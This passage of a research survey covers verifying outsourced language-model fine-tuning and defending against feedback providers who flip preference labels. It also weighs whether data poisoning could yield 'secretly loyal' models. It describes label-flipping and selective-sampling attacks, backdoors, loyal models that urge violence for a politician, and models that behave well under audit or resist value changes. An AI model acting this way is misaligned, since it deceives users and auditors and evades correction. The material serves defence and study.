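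*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended such proofs to language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it covers only LoRA, the adapter method common in hosted jobs. For Llama 3.2 3B, proving one training step on a single example took 122 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, about 137 times the 0.89 seconds the step took without a proof. The paper describes the slowdown as about 1,000 times, which is more than these timings suggest, even counting the 156 seconds needed to commit to the model's weights. The customer could check the proof in under 2 seconds.

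At that speed, proving one pass over 6,192 examples would take nearly nine days on one processor. Preference pairs would probably take longer, since each contains two answers. Checking every AFTUNE block of the larger Llama 3.1 8B would take about 3 seconds of TEE time per example. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different hardware and did different kinds of training, but it shows why Jin and colleagues chose TEEs.

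An operator can avoid most of this computation by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the operator first commits to the model's weights. An auditor then chooses test examples, and the operator proves what score the model gets on them. The commitment prevents the operator from changing the weights to suit those examples. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of how long the model had been trained.

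This could help customers who can't download their model and so can't calculate the reward gaps that DPO training implied for their pairs. Liang and colleagues let the auditor choose the score and compare the model with an earlier version, so an operator could in principle prove those gaps without releasing the weights. But this is still a test of the finished model, and would miss a backdoor unless the examples contained the trigger.

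### Proof-of-training-data

A trusted outsider can check the operator's records without a TEE or a cryptographic proof, if the operator is willing to share them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this proof-of-training-data. The operator hands over the data, the training code and copies of the model saved during the run.

The main test relies on a model doing unusually well on examples it has just seen. If the operator trained on a certain batch between two saved copies of the model, the later copy should show a jump in performance on that batch. The outsider needs to test only about 1% of the data, which takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. If part of the run looks suspicious, the outsider repeats that part.

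The data must also be in a random order that the outsider can check. Choi and colleagues calculate this order from a hash of the dataset, so changing a single character in one example produces a completely different order. Without this rule, a dishonest operator could arrange or invent examples so that a false dataset appeared to produce the finished model. The same rule could supply the agreed order that makes AFTUNE's sampling much more effective.

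Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They detected several kinds of faked records, including an attempt to join two different training runs, and they detected extra data when they repeated the affected part of the run. But they say their method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few parts of the run, as well as small changes to the weights, and either could be enough for a backdoor.

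*PoTS* (2025) proposes checks during training specifically for backdoors. According to the paper, examining only the model's last layer or layers is enough to detect them effectively.

Any method that repeats part of the training needs a limit on how large a difference to accept. Other researchers, and later its own inventors, showed that attackers could hide false records within the difference accepted by proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme on which Choi and colleagues built. AFTUNE's wide margin between rounding errors and useful attacks is encouraging, but independent attackers may find methods that Jin and colleagues didn't try.

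### vTune

A customer can also look for evidence of training without needing the operator's cooperation. In *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024), the customer plants a harmless backdoor in its own data by adding a secret phrase to the end of a few prompts and an unusual sentence to the start of their answers. If the finished model begins its answers with that sentence when a prompt contains the phrase, the operator must have trained on at least some of these examples.

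Zhang and colleagues altered copies of about 0.5% of the examples in most of their datasets and found that ten test prompts were enough. When they tried the method on GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the planted sentence appeared every time. In the workshop version of the paper, Zhang, Potti and Goldblum (2024) put the typical cost at $1–3.

An operator could cheat by finding the planted examples and training only on those. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for them, and it succeeded in only one of 11 tests. In that test, the planted examples made up a tenth of a very small dataset.

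vTune is useful against an operator that skips the training, but offers little protection against one that does all of it and flips labels on one topic. The model would still learn the planted sentence, and the customer would conclude that everything was fine. A customer might get more from the method by planting examples on a topic it suspects the operator of targeting. If the operator flipped every preference on that topic, the model would learn to avoid the planted sentence instead of using it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave both RLHF and DPO to future work.

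| Method | What the customer learns | Reported cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | Whether the checked blocks followed the agreed calculation | 21% more training time and 146 GB per 2,048 examples, plus the checks | Tampering in blocks the customer doesn't check |
| VeriLoRA | Whether every step of adapter training was correct | 122 seconds to prove a step that takes 0.89 seconds | Tampering before or after the proved steps |
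| zkLLMPoT | How a fixed model scores on chosen examples | 131 seconds for the main operations at 13 billion parameters | Anything the examples don't test |
| Proof-of-training-data | Whether the run broadly matches the stated data | 1.3% of the training cost, plus any repeated training | Small additions and backdoors |
| vTune | Whether the operator trained on the customer's file | $1–3 | Flipped labels and added data |

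### What RLHF adds

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on supervised fine-tuning of language models and on image models. Choi and colleagues worked with pretraining, while Liao and colleagues proved steps of LoRA training on ordinary web text. None of them tested RLHF.

DPO should be the easier case. It has one training run on a fixed file, which the customer can hash in advance. It differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly in the formula for the error, which compares two answers and also uses their probabilities under the starting model. AFTUNE would have to record more values for each example, but it could divide and check the run in the same way.

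RLHF with a separate reward model involves at least two training runs, and the operator has to prove that it did both as agreed. It also has to prove that the second run used the reward model from the first. The customer should therefore require the reward model that scores the answers to have the same hash as the one the first run produced. The scoring needs checks too, because an operator could use the right reward model and record the wrong scores.

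In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, every example comes from the customer's file, but in reinforcement learning the language model writes its own answers during training, so the customer can't hash them beforehand. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning for this reason. They also exclude methods that train several models together, such as PPO, which usually trains another model to predict future rewards.

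A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a dishonest operator can cheat by selecting which answers to train on. An operator that wants the model to recommend the operator's own cloud storage could generate many answers to each prompt, discard most of those that don't mention the product, and train on the rest. Each answer would come from the model, each score would be correct, and the operator would perform every update as agreed. An audit that checked only these calculations would find nothing wrong.

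To prevent this, the two sides could agree before training on the random numbers and on how many answers the model writes to each prompt. The TEE could then check that the operator used those random numbers and kept every answer. Regenerating an answer might not produce the same text, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word and possibly everything after it. The TEE would therefore have to follow the recorded answer and check each word choice separately, allowing for cases where two words were almost equally likely. This seems possible, but it would need testing against an operator that deliberately exploits those close cases.

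### Judgements that the customer bought

Even a complete proof of training can't show that the judgements in the file were honest. If a feedback provider flipped labels before delivery, an operator that trained on the file exactly as agreed would still pass every check.

These methods work because anybody with the same inputs can repeat a training step and get the same result, within a small rounding error. If an AI model supplies the judgements, the feedback provider could use the same approach to prove that a particular model, given agreed instructions, produced each one. However, the judging model might itself favour the provider's products.

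When a person compares two answers, there is no calculation for a TEE to repeat.

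## Defences against a dishonest feedback provider

A customer that buys feedback can compare several providers, limit each one's influence, and make lying less profitable.

### Buying each judgement three times

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and honest providers choose it 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The customer sends every pair to three providers and keeps the majority verdict. If all three are honest, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (all three are right 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time).

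If one provider always gives the wrong answer on a target topic, the majority is right only when both honest providers are, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The reward model still scores right answers higher, but the reward gap that fits the majority's labels falls from 2.15 to 0.58. With the dishonest provider alone, every label on the topic would be wrong.

Comparing the three providers exposes the dishonest one. It agrees with an honest provider only when that provider makes a mistake, which happens on 20% of the pairs, while the two honest providers agree with each other on 68%. On 50 pairs, that is about 10 matches against 34. The customer doesn't need to know in advance how often honest raters agree, because they can measure it by comparing the other two providers.

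A provider that expects this comparison can lie less often. If it flips a quarter of its honest labels on the topic, it agrees with the others on 59% of pairs, and the customer needs about 220 shared pairs on that topic to have a good chance of noticing. But the majority label is then right 84.8% of the time, so the provider loses most of the effect of lying. It can also choose a narrow topic. If the topic makes up 1% of the data, even constant lying on it lowers overall agreement only from 68% to 67.5%, so the customer has to compare the providers topic by topic, as with relabelling.

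Redundancy works much less well where opinion is divided. Suppose a customer uses three providers, and honest ones choose the more popular answer only 55% of the time. If one provider is dishonest and always chooses the other answer, the majority picks the popular answer 30% of the time instead of 57%. The dishonest provider agrees with each honest one on 45% of pairs, only slightly less than the 50.5% on which the honest ones agree with each other. The customer would learn more by counting how often each provider prefers a particular company's product. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether responses are real preferences before combining them. If raters made up their answers on the spot, a majority of three is not much more meaningful than a single answer.

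Three judgements cost three times as much as one, so the typical $500,000 contract that Lambert describes would become $1.5 million. A cheaper plan is to send only a tenth of the pairs to the two extra providers, which adds 20% to the cost. If a topic makes up 5% of 10,000 pairs, all three providers would judge 50 pairs on it, enough to expose a provider that always lies. This plan doesn't correct the other 90% of the labels, and it works only if the main provider can't tell which pairs the others also received.

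### Collusion

Majority voting assumes that most of the providers are honest and make their mistakes independently. This table extends the example, with dishonest providers always wrong on the target topic:

| Providers | Dishonest | Majority right on the topic | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 89.6% | 3 times |
| 3 | 1 | 64.0% | 3 times |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 3 times |
| 5 | 0 | 94.2% | 5 times |
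| 5 | 1 | 81.9% | 5 times |
| 5 | 2 | 51.2% | 5 times |

If two of the three providers are dishonest, the comparison becomes misleading. They agree with each other on every pair, while the honest provider agrees with each of them on only 20% of pairs, so the customer might dismiss the honest one. Perfect agreement should look suspicious, but colluding providers could arrange to disagree on some pairs.

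Providers can produce the same errors without colluding. They may have the same owner, use the same subcontractor or recruit the same freelancers, and their raters may copy answers from the same chatbot. A customer should ask who owns each provider and where its raters come from before counting it as an independent source.

### Limiting each provider's share

The customer can also split the pairs among several providers, giving each pair to only one. If five providers each label a fifth of the data and one always lies on the target topic, 64% of the labels on that topic are right. A majority vote of three providers with one liar is equally accurate but triples the labelling cost. If every provider is honest, however, splitting the pairs gives 80% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for the majority vote. Splitting also leaves the customer with no shared pairs on which to compare the providers.

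More generally, if a dishonest provider labels a share s of the pairs on its topic, the share of correct labels on that topic is 0.8 × (1 − s), so false labels outnumber correct ones once s is above 37.5%.

The limit has to apply to each topic as well as to the whole dataset. A customer that sends all its medical questions to one supplier of doctors gives that supplier complete control over medical answers, even if those questions are only 5% of the data. Assigning pairs to providers at random avoids this, but the customer then needs at least two or three providers with doctors.

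Dividing the work also hides part of the dataset from each provider. In Wang and colleagues' test, the attacker read every pair before choosing which labels to flip. A provider with a fifth of the pairs would have to guess what the rest contained. An attacker could respond by winning several contracts under different company names.

### A reward model for each provider

If the providers labelled none of the same pairs, the customer can train a small reward model on each provider's labels and have all the models score the same answers. As in the comparison of two training libraries, the customer can then look for the topics where the scores differ most. Suppose four models score accurate answers about a certain product 1.8 to 2.4 higher than inaccurate ones, and the fifth scores them 1.0 lower. The customer should then read the fifth provider's labels on that product.

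The extra computing costs little if the models are small, but each model learns from only part of the data, so its scores are less reliable. Honest providers may also disagree because their raters live in different countries or have different training, so a flag is a reason to investigate rather than proof of dishonesty.

The customer also has to decide how to combine the models. Averaging is risky, because a provider can exaggerate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with two labellers, and a version with three providers shows how a median helps. Each provider's reward model gives one weight to promoting a product and another to accuracy:

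- Answer A scores 0.5 for promotion and 0.5 for accuracy.
- Answer B scores 0.75 for promotion and 0 for accuracy.

Two honest providers report weights of 0 for promotion and 1 for accuracy. A third provider cares only about promotion. If it honestly reports weights of 1 and 0, the average weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and answer A beats answer B with a score of 0.5 to 0.25. But if it falsely reports a weight of −2 for accuracy, the average weight for accuracy falls to 0, and answer B wins with a score of 0.25 to 0.17.

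The median of the promotion weights (1, 0 and 0) is 0, and the median of the accuracy weights (−2, 1 and 1) is 1. So answer A wins, and the third provider can't change this however much it exaggerates. Kleine Buening and colleagues combine such medians with cautious estimates of each labeller's weights. They prove that a labeller gains little by misreporting if there is enough data, and that the resulting model approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and judgements grow.

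These proofs assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and that training can reach any combination of average feature values within certain limits. They also show that without the second assumption, any method that removes all incentive to lie may achieve only 1/k of the best possible result with k labellers. Reward models based on neural networks don't share a list of comparable weights, so a customer would probably take the median of their scores for each answer instead, which the proofs don't cover.

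*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that ordinary RLHF also approaches a system in which labellers gain nothing by lying, if they can change only which answer they pick and not how strongly they favour it. Both results are about labellers whose own preferences count. A feedback provider is supposed to report what other people prefer, so even truthfully reporting its own wish to promote a product would be an attack. The median is useful to the customer because it limits each provider's influence, whatever its motives.

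A dishonest provider that knows about the median can still push the result towards one end of the honest range. If two honest models give gaps of 1.0 and 2.0, the dishonest provider can use the third to move the median anywhere between them. A provider that controls two of the three models can move the median as far as it likes.

These defences are easier to apply if the customer trains the reward models itself. A supplier that both collects the judgements and trains the reward model could hide disagreements between its raters, or adjust the labels it flips until the finished model looked right. Training in-house removes these opportunities, but false labels do just as much harm when the customer runs the training.

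### Robust forms of DPO

Another approach is to accept that some labels are false and to train in a way that limits the damage. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Write L(A, B) for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair in which the file marks A as chosen and B as rejected, and ε for the probability that somebody has flipped any given label. The robust loss is:

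[(1 − ε) × L(A, B) − ε × L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, over all the labels that might have been flipped, this equals the ordinary loss on the honest labels. For a simple class of models, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the remaining error is at most proportional to:

1 / (1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the number of adjustable parameters. If ε is 30%, the first factor is 2.5, so the customer needs about six times as much data to get the same guarantee as with clean labels.

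The proof assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped. Suppose instead that a provider flips every label on one topic, which makes up 5% of the data, and that honest raters preferred the safe answer in 90% of those pairs. Only 10% of the labels on the topic now favour it. The customer correctly estimates that 5% of all labels are false and sets ε to 5%. If q is the share of labels favouring an answer, the robust loss leads the model to learn a preference of:

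(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 5.6%

The reward gap is then −2.8, compared with −2.2 under ordinary DPO. The robust method strengthens the false preference because it treats the few opposing labels as errors. Conservative DPO, an older alternative, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. In this example the gap is then −1.8, which is smaller but still favours the unsafe answer.

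The customer also has to choose ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest testing several values on held-out data, but if that data came from the same provider, it contains the same false labels. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested several methods with up to 30% of safety labels flipped. Even though the flips were random, robust and conservative DPO only slowed the decline, and both still got noticeably worse at the higher rates.

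### Guarantees against chosen flips

Other methods assume an attacker who chooses which pairs to alter. In Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues' *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), the attacker can read the whole dataset and change any pairs, up to a fraction ε of the total, so all the false labels could be on one topic. The defence fits a reward model, discards the fraction ε of pairs that fit it worst, and repeats. It then judges possible language models by the lowest rewards that are plausible given the data, and chooses the best.

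Mandal and colleagues prove limits on how much average reward the customer loses. If the data covers every kind of behaviour well, the limit is roughly proportional to ε. With less complete coverage, it grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε. When ε is 1%, √ε is 10% and the fourth root is about 32%, but the limits also multiply these values by other terms that depend on the problem.

This guarantee holds even when the errors are concentrated on one topic, but it only covers average reward. If a topic accounts for 1% of prompts, a model could give the worst possible answer to all of them and lose at most 1% of the maximum average reward. Discarding poorly fitting pairs may not help on that topic. If one provider has flipped all the labels there, the pairs that fit worst are the few that still favour the safe answer. But if five providers share the topic and only one lies, most of the poorly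 fitting pairs will be false. The method therefore works best with a limit on each provider's share.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a defence that calculates, for each pair of answers, how much flipping the label could change the training. This depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one is marked as chosen. If the customer expects at most K false labels, the defence removes the K pairs where a flip would do the most damage, without trying to guess which labels are false.

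In one test, the attacker flipped 30% of 160,000 labels, choosing the pairs where flips had the most impact. Removing those pairs reduced the trained model's divergence from a clean model, from 0.155 to 0.018. Removing pairs helped much less against an attacker aiming for a particular behaviour, reducing the divergence by 9% compared with a method that only held the model closer to its starting point.

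A provider that knows about this rule could flip the labels on pairs whose answers differ mainly in a brand name, since these pairs would probably stay in the data. The guarantee covers every choice of K flips, but only for a simple type of model, and the limit may be too loose to be useful. When the attacker flipped a smaller share of the labels, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack, which matters if a provider needs to flip only a few percent of them.

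Mandal and colleagues' method also needs an estimate of how much of the data is false, which a provider pretending to be honest won't disclose. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that learning from a fixed set of corrupted data is generally impossible without knowing the corrupted share.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, study training that requests new judgements as it goes. Their defence repeats each comparison many times and assumes the attacker can alter only a limited number of the answers. In a simulated grid, the trained program made the best move 97.72% of the time, the same as without an attack. But their reported formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion judgements per comparison, with the attacker altering fewer than one in a million. They also say that no algorithm can defend against an attacker who can alter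 an unlimited number of answers. A provider that supplies every judgement could alter as many as it wanted.

### Paying for honest answers

A customer could try to make honesty more profitable than lying. Preferences can't be checked against correct answers, so economists have designed peer prediction schemes, which pay people according to how their reports match other people's.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) scores each rater using other raters' comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Suppose one rater prefers a detailed weather answer to a vague one, and two other raters compare a third answer with each of these. If the detailed answer really is better, the third answer should beat the vague one more often than it beats the detailed one. The first rater therefore earns 2 points if the third answer beats the vague one and loses to the detailed one, loses 2 points if both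 results are reversed, and otherwise gets nothing.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their payment scheme, a rater who expects the others to be honest earns most by being honest too. The customer has to buy additional comparisons, up to six times as many as it otherwise would. If all the raters report the opposite of what they think, the matches between their answers stay the same, and so do the payments. A provider that employs all three raters could therefore flip every label on a topic and lose nothing, so the customer would have to compare raters from different providers.

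The way a customer pays can also weaken the incentive to report honestly. Peer prediction schemes usually guarantee that honesty maximises a person's average score, but real payments often don't rise in proportion to the score, as with a bonus for passing a threshold. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found that no existing scheme naturally gives a stronger guarantee without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are only two possible reports.

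Peer prediction can also be used with AI judges. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that the method rewards honesty if the models all start with the same expectations, or if the pool of models is large and diverse. Several AI judges from one company might meet neither condition.

Checking reports against a few trusted evaluations is simpler than peer prediction and may work better. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) found that it gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes, which people can also satisfy without effort. This supports using control questions where the customer has reliable answers.

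None of these schemes deals with a provider that gains from the finished model. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that researchers studying peer prediction had assumed people care only about their payment, not about how anybody uses their reports. But this attacker cares mainly about how the customer uses its labels.

Suppose the customer pays a bonus of $10 for each honest label, and the provider has to flip 2,000 of 44,000 labels to make the model favour its product. Flipping them costs the provider $20,000 in lost bonuses. If the extra sales are worth $1 million, it will flip them anyway. To remove the incentive, the customer would have to raise the bonus to $500 a label. The customer doesn't know which labels the provider would flip, so it would have to offer the bonus on all 44,000, at a cost of $22 million.

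*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves a general version of this for forecasts. In its example, a city pays experts to estimate flood risk, but some of them would profit from a new flood barrier. No payment scheme with a limited budget can rule out manipulation. The unavoidable distortion grows at least in proportion to the experts' outside gains divided by the city's payment budget. It shrinks as the number of experts rises, which is another argument for limiting each provider's share.

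The city can at least base its payments on whether a flood later occurred, but no later event shows whether a preference label was right. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer-prediction scheme that handles outside gains.

### Contracts and law

A customer can use the contract to discourage lying without paying a bonus on every label. The contract can forbid false labels and require the provider to disclose its owners and subcontractors, record each judgement, and let an auditor see the judgements it discarded. Access to the discarded judgements matters most when a provider steers the model by choosing which honest judgements to pass on.

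Proving that a provider lied would be difficult because honest raters often disagree. The contract could instead set a measurable standard, such as a minimum level of agreement with independent raters on every topic, and a penalty for missing it, so that the customer wouldn't have to prove intent. But a provider could stay just above the minimum, and a small provider might go bankrupt before paying a large penalty.

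In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of these defences compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 15 requires technical measures to prevent and detect data poisoning where appropriate. This duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market, which would usually be the customer here, and it doesn't pass to a supplier who deceives that company.

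Article 25 requires this company to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services or components for the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. The requirement probably covers purchased judgements and hosted training, and would give a customer a reason to insist on records and audits. It doesn't apply to suppliers who make tools public under a free and open-source licence, so the developers of a library such as TRL would normally be exempt.

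Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet, because an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the high-risk rules will not cover many customers, including a company training an ordinary writing assistant. These customers will have to rely on their contracts and general law.

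*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers partly by what they can control, including the training data, labels, model and source code. A customer can use these categories to list what each supplier could change, and the contract can require a check on each item.

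## The argument that this threat could be catastrophic

A model that recommends the wrong product or refuses too few harmful requests does real damage, but people can usually find the fault and repair it. A catastrophe here means much greater harm that would be hard to reverse, such as a small group using AI to seize power. The argument that a dishonest provider could cause one has five premises:

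1. One provider's work reaches models that many people use or that hold real power.
2. The provider can give such a model a lasting aim, and not only a flaw on one topic.
3. The customer doesn't find it.
4. The aim survives later training.
5. The model can act on it with grave effect.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If, for illustration, each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 40% each, it would be about 1%. Nobody has reliable figures for these premises, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

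### Reach into important models

Several leading laboratories buy from the same suppliers. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese article relaying a report by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor claims to be the leading laboratories' main supplier of data for training models that carry out tasks by themselves.

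No company has a monopoly, though. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch in August 2026, gives annualised revenue of $2 billion for Mercor, more than $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1, before these companies pay their experts. Snorkel AI has passed $350 million, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (2026), and Futurum Group's *Mercor’s Acquisition of Deeptune* (2026) gives $1.13 billion for Scale AI. Mercor has about 40% of these five companies' combined revenue. Its share of the whole market is smaller, because the figures leave out Surge AI, Turing and others. Futurum puts Scale's share of a much broader data-services market at 7.6%, which would make that market worth about $15 billion and give Mercor about 13% of it.

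How many companies a provider supplies matters more than its market share, because tampering with a few percent of the data can be enough to change a model. Inc. Russia also reports that Micro1 can sell some of its data to several customers at once, so one tampered dataset could be used to train several companies' models.

The strongest objection to this premise is that leading laboratories now rely less on human preferences. They have invested heavily in reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, often from a program. In a guest post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain call these environments central to how the laboratories train models, and cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. Scale has said that nearly half of its new training projects involve them, according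 to Sacra's *Competitors Bundling Environments and Labor*. Laboratories generally don't publish how much of their training still uses human preferences. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that all valuable training data would keep some human input for the foreseeable future, but his company sells such data.

Training with scoring programs reduces the influence of a company that only compares answers, but it still leaves room for outside providers. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that laboratories have outsourced much of the work of building environments, which include these programs. Whoever writes the scoring program decides which results earn a reward, so a dishonest builder could give full marks to code with a particular security hole. The customer can at least read the program and run it again, which nobody can do with a person's preference.

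An environment can also corrupt the training data. In one attack studied in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the attacker plants malicious content in some of the web pages or tools that a trusted model uses while collecting training examples for another model. The attack poisoned 200 of the 4,000 examples.

The market evidence supports the first premise fairly well. A large supplier already contributes to several of the most widely used models, although there is no public estimate of how much any one supplier influences them.

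### From a flaw to a lasting aim

Flipped labels can make a model favour a company whenever that company comes up, but the argument for catastrophe depends on a model that pursues somebody's interests across many situations. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) says a model has a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, and the model's users, operators and auditors don't know. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies secret loyalties that are hard to detect as a risk factor for a small group seizing power with AI.

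Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties by how often they become active and how freely the model chooses what to do. A simple backdoor is narrow in both respects because one trigger leads to one response. With the most worrying kind of loyalty, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation and uses its own judgement about how to help the principal.

For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models encouraged users who expressed extreme views to act on them, even violently, if doing so would help a certain politician. Some of the conversations taught the models to refuse when the user's views didn't fit or would have helped a different politician.

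All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, and showed it for the wrong politician at most once in 100 conversations. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples of refusal, that error rate rose to 19 in 100 for the 7-billion-parameter model. An attacker therefore needs a lot of data to keep a loyalty narrow, whereas a simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

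These models recognised one kind of situation and gave one kind of response, and they learned this from example answers, not from preference pairs. Kwon and colleagues say it is still an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to serve its principal. A reader's comment on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that current methods might, because base models have read a great deal by advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees and so may already know how to favour somebody without being obvious about it. This is a plausible prediction, not an experimental result.

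A feedback provider that only chooses between answers would find this especially hard, because the model would first have to write some answers that served the principal. A company that writes example answers or builds environments has a better chance, and a platform operator that holds the weights has the best chance.

Most of these researchers focus on attackers other than feedback providers. Davidson and colleagues focus on the leaders of institutions. In the essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee is most concerned about states and the leaders of AI companies. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorists. It names RLHF data as a target, but says that attackers need insider access to poison most of it because it comes from private sources. A feedback provider is one of those sources, so it already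 has that access.

Kwon and colleagues allow that the principal could be a corporation. Research on ordinary data poisoning is closer to the case of a dishonest provider. In another attack in *Malice in Agentland*, the attacker poses as a data provider. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that developers often get preference data from third parties and can't always verify its integrity.

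### Escaping detection

Lamerton and Roger's tests found nothing when auditors could only talk to the models and didn't know which politician to ask about, and earlier sections describe attacks that get past other tests. But Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) says that tests of this kind could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though this may change as models get better at hiding secrets. Both could be right. A narrow loyalty is easy to miss because it rarely affects the model's behaviour, while a broad one gives auditors many more chances to catch it, unless the model recognises the test and behaves well until it ends.

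Grok 4 is a real example of undisclosed influence. In July 2025, people found that it consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, and Kwon and colleagues don't claim that anyone planned it. The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its developer intending it, and that outsiders can discover this.

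A leading laboratory has better tools than most customers, including access to the model's weights and everything its suppliers delivered. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each of several training sets and rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that received the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of three was. A laboratory that investigated that conversation could have uncovered the attack.

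Screening works less well if the text looks innocent. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. Flipped labels are also hard to screen for.

Auditors can instead test for loyalty to particular people and organisations, called principals. Banerjee estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority principals, plus up to about 2,000 more if auditors include everyone at the laboratories with access to the training systems. His list leaves out suppliers, but adding a few dozen companies and their owners wouldn't make it much longer. However, a loyalty may appear only in certain situations. Testing 25 principals in 100 situations each, with 20 conversations per combination, takes 50,000 conversations, and those situations might still not include the one that triggers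 the loyalty.

### Surviving later training

A supplier doesn't control what happens to a model after the customer trains it on the supplier's data. In Banerjee's example, an attacker adds a loyalty nine months into a year of training, and the remaining three months of honest training could remove it. Banerjee argues that the attacker would therefore have to train the model to resist changes to its values, including by pretending to be loyal to its developers. This is much harder than planting a backdoor. Some backdoors have survived safety training, but nobody has shown that a broad loyalty would.

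Preference training usually comes late, which helps the attacker because less training follows it. But Banerjee points out that laboratories keep updating their models after release, so an attacker can't rely on theirs being the last training the model receives.

A supplier with a long contract can add more tampered data with every delivery, an advantage that Banerjee doesn't discuss. But each delivery also gives the customer another chance to notice. If the customer had an independent 10% chance of detecting the tampering in each delivery, it would have about a 65% chance of detecting it at least once in ten deliveries.

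A single supplier may also contribute to several stages of training. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments, so it can now sell both environments and expert feedback. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that attacks at different stages are far more serious when combined. Kwon and colleagues add that an attack split between stages may look harmless at each one. A laboratory that checks each purchase separately could miss such an attack.

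### Acting with grave effect

Banerjee suggests three abilities that could make a secret loyalty catastrophic: automating AI research, persuading people better than any human can, and controlling robots or other physical systems. He thinks any one of them would be enough and expects automated research to come first. A secretly loyal model that trained its successors could pass the loyalty on to them without further help from the attacker. OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, according to SemiAnalysis.

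The danger doesn't depend entirely on future abilities. Kwon and colleagues say that leading models already support military targeting, serve military personnel on classified networks and write large amounts of software. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model in 2028 that adds subtle security flaws only to American software. By the time its developer discovers this nine months later, foreign spies have used the flaws to enter banks, military systems and infrastructure. This attack requires a widely used model with a backdoor, but the model doesn't have to plan on its own, so the attack could lead to catastrophe without the most demanding form of the second premise. However, the attackers in this scenario are foreign intelligence officers who poison public code, not a feedback provider.

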